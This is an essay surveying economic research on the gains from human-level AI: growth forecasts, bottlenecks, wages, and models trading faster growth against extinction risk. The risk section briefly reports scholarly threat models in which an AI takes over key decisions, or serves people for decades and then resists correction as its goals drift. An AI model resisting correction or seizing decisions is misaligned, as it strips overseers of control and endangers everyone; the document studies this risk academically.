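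Fast growth is unsurprising if a machine that can do an average American's job costs only $15,000, but that price is doubtful. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's computing power implies a cost of $150 to $1.5 million per machine worker. At 10^16 operations a second, a worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced to reach 30 percent growth. At 10^17, no saving rate would be high enough. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving rate, but Erdil and Besiroglu conservatively assume that chip prices stay the same.

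They also assume that software uses the hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and that depreciation is far below 30 percent a year, although AI chips go out of date quickly. If machines and equipment lost 20 percent of their value each year, the saving rate would have to be about 33 percent instead of 20 percent. The calculation shows that explosive growth is possible at plausible prices, but a tenfold error in one very uncertain number would overturn that conclusion.

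A third route to explosive growth is a sudden burst of automation, which could raise output sharply within a few years even if growth later slowed. Russell's scenario comes close to this. Going from $76 trillion to $750 trillion takes growth of about 26 percent a year over ten years, or 12 percent a year over twenty.

### How fast the forecasts are

The economist Robin Hanson made an early estimate in 2001. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, machines in his model are expensive at first and do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, but eventually they do most jobs. Annual growth then rises from 4.3 percent to around 40 percent, because the workforce can expand about as fast as computing improves.

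Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds are about even that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Their estimate allows for the possibility that widespread automation never comes, so the gap between them and Davidson is wider than it first appears. If they gave automation an 80 percent chance, for example, their probability of explosive growth given automation would be about 63 percent.

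They warn against being very confident in this. They fault many objections to explosive growth for lacking numbers, and they think governments could prevent it only through lasting global cooperation. But their own numbers come from models that economists have tested only on economies where nobody could manufacture workers.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the feedback between AI spending and economic output, and anyone can run it online. Spending on AI pays for chips and research, which increase *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets machines take over more kinds of task, and lets people run more copies of the AI on tasks machines already do. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into AI. Users can change the model to limit the energy supply, make machines poorer substitutes for people, or add an input such as land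 that no investment can increase.

In the standard version of GATE, a benevolent planner who knows the future invests to maximize the value of everyone's consumption over time. Real investors would probably invest less, because they are uncertain about the future and can't capture all the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings that account for both of these differences. It omits productivity growth from outside AI, which would tend to make its results too low, and shortages of training data, which would tend to make them too high. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting a growth rate.

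Forecasts vary widely once more skeptical views are included. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found predictions that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

The gains could become a large multiple of today's economy even without explosive growth. The research organization RAND simulated one world in which AI can fully replace workers and another in which it remains a tool that people use. Annual growth was faster with full replacement, by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND presents these results as an upper bound because it assumes that developers succeed in making such AI safe. Adding the median difference to ordinary growth of 3 percent a year would make output after 50 years about 3.5 times what it would otherwise be.

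### What investors' spending shows

Investors are putting a lot of money into AI. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies' planned capital spending was up 77 percent from the year before. Revenue has grown quickly too. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put Anthropic's *run rate* (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $65 billion. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion.

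Russell thinks the prospect of quadrillions attracts more investment as the goal gets closer, so that even a trillion dollars for data centers is not a lot of money. Some investors may see it that way, but people who expect AI to be only a very good business could reasonably spend just as much as people who expect a tenfold economy. If the $725 billion bought equipment that lasted five years, it would earn a 10 percent return by bringing in about $190 billion a year after running costs, or 0.15 percent of world output. Even if the companies spent that much every year, they would need to bring in less than $1 trillion a year in total, under 1 percent of world output.

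Revenue doesn't measure social value either. It leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and it doesn't subtract what the service costs to provide or any harm the service does to others. Some of the revenue is also money that customers would otherwise have spent on other products.

Chips and data centers count as output, so the construction boom raises measured output before the machines have made anyone more productive. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and attributed a slight upgrade largely to investment in AI. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports that the fund noted this investment is coming ahead of widespread productivity gains, and that it described a scenario in which AI disappoints and American shares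 fall by 20 percent. Investors are spending this money because they expect large profits, but they could be wrong.

### Who would get the gains

Even if human-level machines made the world many times richer, their developers might not earn much of the gain. If several companies sold equally good machine workers, competition would push the price down toward the cost of running them, and customers would get most of the benefit. A single company with a long lead could keep far more, and so could the owners of anything scarce that the machines needed, such as chip factories, energy or land.

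Song (2026) argues in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* that the rate of profit falls to zero as machines replace all labor. This conclusion depends on the Marxian assumption that only human labor creates new value, which would leave no source of profit once machines do all the work. Even in Song's model, machines can keep increasing the amount of goods while profits vanish.

Wages can also rise while labor's share of income falls. If the share halves while output per person quadruples, average wages double. A milder version of this happened between 2004 and 2024, when output per hour rose 58 percent and labor income rose 53 percent, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) puts the fall in labor's share at 1.6 percentage points, which cost workers $2.4 trillion in 2024. Nearly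 40 percent of the fall came in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, simulated economies with many different settings and found that the labor share depended mainly on capital per worker, while wages rose with the stock of knowledge.

Wages could fall outright, the argument goes, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures show how large the fall might be. In their model, the United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of capital per worker, and this equipment is much of the reason workers are productive enough to earn what they do. If a new machine worker costs only $15,000, investors will do better to build workers than more equipment until each worker,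 human or machine, has only about $6,400 of equipment. Their formula makes the wage proportional to equipment per worker raised to the power 0.3, so the wage would fall to about 28 percent of its present level while the economy grew by 30 percent a year.

Better technology would push wages back up, but productivity would have to rise about 3.5-fold to return them to their earlier level. Each halving of the cost of a machine worker would cut wages by another 19 percent.

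Some economists would reply that, because of comparative advantage, people can find work even if machines are better at everything, since each machine has something more valuable to do. This holds while machines are scarce, but it guarantees only that an employer would hire a person at some wage, which might not cover the rent. People would do better in jobs where customers want a human being, such as performing or caring for children, and in jobs that machines could not yet do, where wages might rise steeply for as long as that lasted. GATE has two extreme settings for displaced workers. Either they all move smoothly into the remaining tasks, or they all leave the workforce for good.

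If wages fell, people who owned shares in the machines could still grow rich, but people whose only asset was their labor could not. Most people's standard of living would then depend less on total output than on who owned the machines and how governments taxed and shared the income from them.

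## The case that bottlenecks would keep the gains smaller or slower

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on machines being able to take over nearly all of people's work. Many economists think that if machines took over only most of it, the work left to people would limit output. They usually illustrate this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster joints. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of economic development after those rings, and economists now call a task that limits the whole result in this way a *weak link*.

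Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017, in a model where machines take over tasks in both production and research. Growth in the model could in principle become infinite, but *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarizes the main finding differently: sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Work that people still have to do, such as deciding which matrix a computer should invert, limits the gain from faster computation.

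The historical record seems to favor this view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that average American income has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at that rate. But they all left people with essential work to do, so the record is weaker evidence about machines that would leave none.

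### What free software would be worth

The arithmetic is easiest with an elasticity of substitution of one half, because tasks then combine like the stages of a journey, whose times add up. Let *X* be the amount of work done on the tasks that machines will take over, and *Z* the amount done on all the others. Output *Y* then satisfies

1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + *b*/*Z*,

where the constants *a* and *b* set how much each group of tasks matters. In competitive markets, each group earns a share of income equal to its share of this sum. So if the first group earns a share *s*, then *a*/*X* = *s*/*Y* and *b*/*Z* = (1 − *s*)/*Y*. Now suppose machines do the first group for nothing, in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes. The first term disappears, and output rises to *Y*/(1 − *s*). (This is Amdahl's law with one part of the job infinitely fast.)

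Software accounts for about 2 percent of American income, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. If machines did for free the tasks that account for 30 percent of income, output would rise by 43 percent. If those tasks accounted for 90 percent, output would rise tenfold. These are upper limits, because no real machine is free.

For any elasticity *σ* below one, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that output is multiplied by

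[1/(1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

| Share of income earned by the free tasks | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30 percent | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If the elasticity were one or more, making even a single task free would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think it is below one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They also consider what would happen if AI did all the work that people do by thinking, for free and in unlimited amounts. They take this work to account for half of labor's income, or a third of total income. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain in output of only about 19 percent (their draft has 18).

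Their evidence for a low elasticity includes computing's share of American business income, which rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing got cheaper and businesses used far more of it. If businesses could easily use computing in place of other things, that share would have kept growing. Jones and Tonetti also cite a review of many studies, which puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms that buy more machines also give them more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. But nobody has observed an economy in which 90 percent of the work was free, and in that row of the table the gain is 2.7 times with an elasticity of 0.3 and ten times with 0.5.

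### When workers move and capital grows

The assumption that nothing else changes is unrealistic beyond the first year or two. Suppose that thinking work, other human work and the tasks already done by machines each earn a third of income, and that the elasticity is one half. If thinking becomes free, output first rises to 1.5 times its original level. If the people who used to do the thinking all move into the remaining human work and do it as well as those already there, they double the amount of it, and output reaches 2 times its original level. A richer economy also saves more, and once capital has grown in proportion to output, output reaches 4 times its original level.

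With an elasticity of 0.3, the three figures are 1.19, 1.48 and 2.7, so the gain rises from 19 percent to almost 170 percent without any change in the technology. A fourfold rise spread over 30 years adds roughly 4.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far from explosive.

The middle step is doubtful. Many accountants would make poor electricians, and retraining takes years. If displaced workers never found other work, as in one setting in *GATE*, output in the example with an elasticity of one half would end up at twice its old level instead of four times.

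Even the larger gain would happen only once. If 5 percent of tasks could never be automated and machines could do unlimited amounts of the rest, output would rise to 3.6 times its original level, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent. Economists call this pattern *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who noticed that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, and so costs more and more relative to machine-made goods.

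### Why growth might speed up slowly

Jones and Tonetti also make a more ambitious claim about how quickly machines would take over the remaining tasks. They start with American private business from 1950 to 2023, where *total factor productivity*, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, grew 1.2 percent a year. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. For example, a graduate without a computer is probably no better at inverting matrices now than in 1950. Growth therefore came largely from moving work from people to machines. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have been lost.

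The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's work is how they measured automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks businesses need and judge how automated each one was at different dates. This put the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was really half as fast, their method guarantees only that machines improved 0.1 points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it.

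They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas that produce more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate of the whole private business sector. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

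A number called Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, accounts for most of the difference. It is roughly

Φ ≈ [*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)] / *g*,

where *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks, *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the economy's initial growth rate. Above 1, growth explodes. With *h* at 0.5 percent, *x* at 1.7 percent and *g* at 3 percent, Φ comes to about 1. With the computer industry's *x* of 4 percent, it is about 2.

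Φ is so close to 1 that the cautious forecast could easily fail in the long run. Jones and Tonetti's exact figure is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though only after a very long transition. If I change only the elasticity in the formula, from 0.3 to 0.5, Φ becomes 1.3 and growth explodes. But the 19 percent depends on the population growing by 1 percent a year forever. With Φ below 1 and a constant population, long-run growth would be zero.

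Competition could also weaken the feedback from AI to new ideas. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier for a company to attempt a radical invention, but it also helps rivals, so the inventor has less time to profit before somebody replaces the product. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may switch to safer, smaller improvements. The researchers cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. The threefold gap may partly reflect which scientists chose to adopt AI.

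These growth rates don't measure everything people would gain. Conversable Economist suggests that extra decades of healthy life could matter more than any effect on output.

### When nothing essential needs a person

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He divides that work into *bottleneck* work, which is essential to continued growth, and *supplementary* work, which is everything else. If the quantity of bottleneck work stopped rising while output kept growing, the value of each extra hour of it would rise without limit.

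As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and output then grows with the supply of computing power. Wages settle at what the computing power needed to replace a worker could earn elsewhere. If computers could reproduce everything people do 99 times over, human work would earn about 1 percent of income, and at 999 times over it would earn 0.1 percent. Labor's share of income falls toward zero, though people may keep working and their wages need not fall.

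Restrepo also thinks that much of today's work may never be automated. According to Fortune (2026), he expects computing power to go instead to work such as reducing existential risks. So the survival of many human jobs would not show that growth was being held back. That depends on whether any of the remaining jobs are essential to growth, since even one such job could limit the whole economy.

In their *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. But his definition assumes that machines can do all valuable work at some finite cost, and so assumes away the main dispute, which is whether any weak link is permanent. It also includes physical work, which goes beyond human-level reasoning.

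### Physical work and checking

Marc Bara of the ESADE business school in Barcelona addresses that gap in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). The paper relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often very hard for machines, while mathematics is comparatively easy for them. If some essential physical task could never be automated at any cost, workers would keep a fixed share of income however much computing power there was.

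The share is fixed because Bara assumes an elasticity of one between thinking and physical work. With an elasticity of one half and unlimited thinking, physical work would earn nearly all income, and growth would slow to the pace of that work. Bara's assumption therefore implies faster growth than Jones and Tonetti's, but a smaller share of income for workers.

In his numerical example, machines take over thinking after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Those dates mean little, because the example covers only about half a million full-time workers and appears to use an estimate of the world's AI computing power per *second* as if it were the total for a year. Correcting that reduces the 92 years to about 6. His qualitative point doesn't depend on the dates, but it requires a task that no machine could ever do. Human bodies are physical systems too, so the most likely examples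 are jobs where the customer insists on a person.

Checking could also be scarce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The machine's cost falls as computing gets cheaper, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. If a report takes a person eight hours to write and two to check, automating the writing lets the same people produce at most five times as many reports.

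Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so companies that automate junior jobs will later have fewer people who can check the work. Using AI to check AI is risky if both miss the same mistakes. Companies under pressure may skip the checking, and measured output would then rise along with unnoticed mistakes.

But people already rely on plenty of work they can't check. Most passengers couldn't inspect a jet engine, but they trust the airline because of its record and the regulators. Some machine work is also easy to verify, such as the proofs in Lean and the Bun port, which has a large set of tests. And a machine that reasoned as well as a competent auditor could audit as well as one. People would still need to know that it was independent and who would pay if it was wrong.

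### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people conflate processes that move at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and then workers and organizations change their habits to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last step to take decades, because organizations change slowly and because a tool that is usually right is not good enough for hospitals or power stations. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

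Electricity is the standard precedent. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, drew on the economic historian Paul David's account of American factories' switch to electric power, which was not complete until the 1940s. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came when each machine had its own motor and the factory could be laid out around the work. Jones, in slides for a May 2026 talk, gives the more recent example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a desert race showed that they could work.

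A human-level machine might spread faster than electric motors did. A company could give it the same software, instructions and manager as a new employee, and it could then help redesign the company. New firms could start without old habits. Laws and liability would still take time to change, but much of the delay with earlier technologies came from people having to adapt to them.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably affect within ten years, a little under 5 percent, by average cost savings of about 14 percent. This gave a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

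Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest because his savings figures came from early chat assistants that helped people with fairly easy tasks. By 2026, companies were giving agents jobs that would take a person hours or days. His method of multiplying the share of tasks affected by the savings on those tasks is still useful for small changes. Savings of 50 percent on a third of all tasks would give a total gain of about 17 percent, so the disagreement is mostly about which figures to use.

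### What the productivity data measure

Programming offers the clearest evidence of weak links so far, because companies adopted AI there first. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their work. If an elasticity of one half applies here too, and coding became 2.8 times as fast, the 30 percent rise in releases implies that coding had been about 36 percent of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. This estimate is rough because some of the extra code may have been worthless, which would make the bottleneck look tighter than it is.

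Large companies show a similar gap. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of all American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. That is fast for a business technology, but nearly four in five firms still don't use AI.

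Radiology is an example of why counting the tasks machines can do may be misleading. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do much besides reading scans. When a machine takes over part of such a job, the remaining work can become more valuable, but wages fall when it takes over the whole job, as it may for taxi drivers.

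This evidence is all about tools that still need people. It shows that bottlenecks are real, but it can't show how output would respond to machines that did the reviewing, testing and selling as well as the coding. It may not show much about current tools either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that early findings are weak signals, because lasting effects of new technologies take years to appear in the data and AI keeps changing.

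### What would separate the two sides

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The optimists can accept the formula and still dispute its inputs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that Jones's fastest scenario, in a version newer than the March draft, has growth of 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and coauthors in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

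The gains therefore depend heavily on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, automating nine-tenths of those tasks would take about 135 years. At the computer industry's 4 percent, it would take 58 years, and at 20 percent, less than 12. Past rates are a reasonable guide if each task needs its own invention, as threshing and typing did, but a poor one if a single system can learn thousands of jobs, as a machine with human-level reasoning could for work done by thinking. Robots that learned physical jobs as readily would take over much of the remaining work.

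Researchers could measure this rate directly by fixing a broad list of tasks that businesses pay for and recording each year how many get done with no human involvement, even in checking the work. A rate that stayed well above 4 percent would favor the optimists. If the rate rose in programming but hardly anywhere else, Jones and Tonetti would look right.

Income shares are another way to test whether weak links persist. If they do, spending on AI should eventually shrink as a share of income while AI gets cheaper, as spending on computers did, and pay should rise in the jobs that machines can't do. If the links are disappearing, capital's share should keep climbing toward 100 percent. The difference would take much longer to show up in total output. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation, an economy that will one day automate everything and one that never will grow almost identically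 for the next 75 years.

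## What the gains are worth against a chance of catastrophe

Estimates of what human-level machines would be worth usually assume that nothing goes badly wrong. But some researchers think there is a real chance that such machines would kill everyone, so economists have begun to ask what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends more on how much extra wealth would matter to people who are already well off than on how rich the machines would make them.

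### When to stop

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) sets out the standard model. In its simplest version, advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but each year of use carries a chance *δ* of human extinction. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, to run the AI. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*).

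Another year of use is worth the risk as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent, society should keep going until *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the *utility function*, which converts consumption *c* into well-being:

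*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1.

Death counts as zero, and *ū* sets how much better life is than death. The curvature *γ* determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), *v* doesn't reach 10 until people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, *v* reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop when *v* reaches 5, and because *v* is already 6, society should never start.

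### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, the only risk of extinction comes at the moment people switch the AI on. If they survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2. Suppose the curvature is 2 and present consumption is set to 1. A *v* of 6 then requires utility to be 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life now has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7.

Jones discounts future well-being at 2 percent a year, half for impatience (net of births) and half for deaths. Total well-being is then

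- 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325 without AI
- 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7 with AI, if humanity survives.

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Unlimited consumption from the first day would raise total well-being only to 350 and the acceptable risk only to 7.1 percent.

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
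|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows the effect of longer lives. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, total well-being in the worked example would be 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458, and the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Extra consumption can make each year at most a sixth better, while extra years add well-being at the full rate. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

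Jones prefers a curvature above 1 partly because he finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Most estimates from people's ordinary economic behavior are also above 1. But nobody has observed how people value consumption a hundred times today's, and much of that consumption might be of things that don't exist yet.

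### A much lower limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first circulated in 2025) reaches a far more cautious result. In its main case, the curvature of utility is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would go ahead only if it was at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable immediate risk is 45 percent.

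The 0.28 percent depends heavily on an assumption about how far above subsistence people already live. In this model well-being is zero at bare subsistence, and the published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. Someone spending $47,000 a year would then need only $1 a year to survive. People that far above subsistence already have more than 99 percent of the maximum well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Adjusting the model to match Jones's value raises the acceptable risk to about 16 percent.

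Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI could serve people well for decades and then cause a disaster, because its goals no longer fit new circumstances and it resists correction. Jones's model leaves this out because it includes only a single risk at the start.

### Where the probabilities come from

Jones calls his annual risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". He needs no such figure for his one-time gamble, where he calculates the highest acceptable risk, but anyone using the result still has to compare it with an actual probability.

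Growiec and Prettner break that probability into steps. Let *p*₁ be the chance that people build AI that can do all valuable work, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that they come to do so later. The chance of catastrophe is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If every step has a 50 percent chance, the total is about 19 percent. The formula makes it easier to see where people disagree, but nobody has asked experts for the probability of each step, so Growiec and Prettner chose values to fit the totals that well-known people have given. Those totals range from under 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development.

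Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. At a curvature of 2, a 10 percent risk is about twice what faster growth alone would justify, but about a third of what would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate. Two people who agree on the risk could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if only one of them expects medical breakthroughs.

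### Who gains and who bears the risk

Everyone would bear the risk of extinction, but people would not value the gains equally. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an average American and only 2.5 to someone with half as much to spend. In Jones's first model, a 2 percent annual risk is too high for the average American but acceptable to the poorer person, provided the poorer person's own consumption grows by 10 percent a year. If wages fell and the owners of the machines took the gains, workers would bear the risk without benefiting.

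Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to be made by a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers, they think, suggest an exceptional tolerance for risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole, because they lose nothing if future generations never exist.

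Jones's model gives a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same weight as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to have children or rebuild. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, notes that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but not extinction. It also notes that expecting extinction perversely gives people less reason to care about the future, and so less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

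### Whether waiting loses the benefits

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If machines far more capable than people cured aging, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such machines would then lengthen the average life as long as

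(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The limit is 97 percent. If the machines added only 20 years of life, it would be 33 percent.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would reject such a gamble if asked, and that many care about future generations as well as their own lifespan. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before going ahead. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the website LessWrong, Bostrom replied to critics that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one worth examining separately.

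The 97 percent figure also compares launching now with never launching. People could instead wait until the machines were safer, which would postpone the benefits for most of those now alive. In Bostrom's other calculations, which include this option, the best delay is usually under ten years. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly, or when people discount the future.

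About 170,000 people die every day, or 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. If a successful launch would save nearly everyone still alive, then as a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than 0.75 percent of its current level. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, for example, a year's safety work would have to lower the risk to about 9.3 percent.

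Jones's limits on acceptable risk fall sharply if waiting is an option. Suppose that a ten-year delay would make the AI completely safe. In the worked example with longer lives, the risk worth taking to avoid the delay is about 6 percent, instead of 29. The drop is even larger for his most surprising result, in which giving more weight to the distant future makes a risk of 91 percent acceptable because so many future people would live longer. That result assumes they would never get those longer lives without the gamble. If they would get them ten years later, the acceptable risk is about 5 percent.

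Delay has other drawbacks, since a war or an engineered pandemic could strike in the meantime, and a badly designed pause might not make anyone safer. The argument for waiting depends on how much each year of delay would reduce the risk, which is as uncertain as the risk itself.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build the machines. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

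In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to a year's output would remove a quarter of it. Without counting future generations, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, though it was zero in a third of them.

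These figures seem to contain an error. Spending 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' output, but Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's output. The model appears to include the cost of only one of the ten years. When all ten are included, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the best amount is about 8 percent of output a year.

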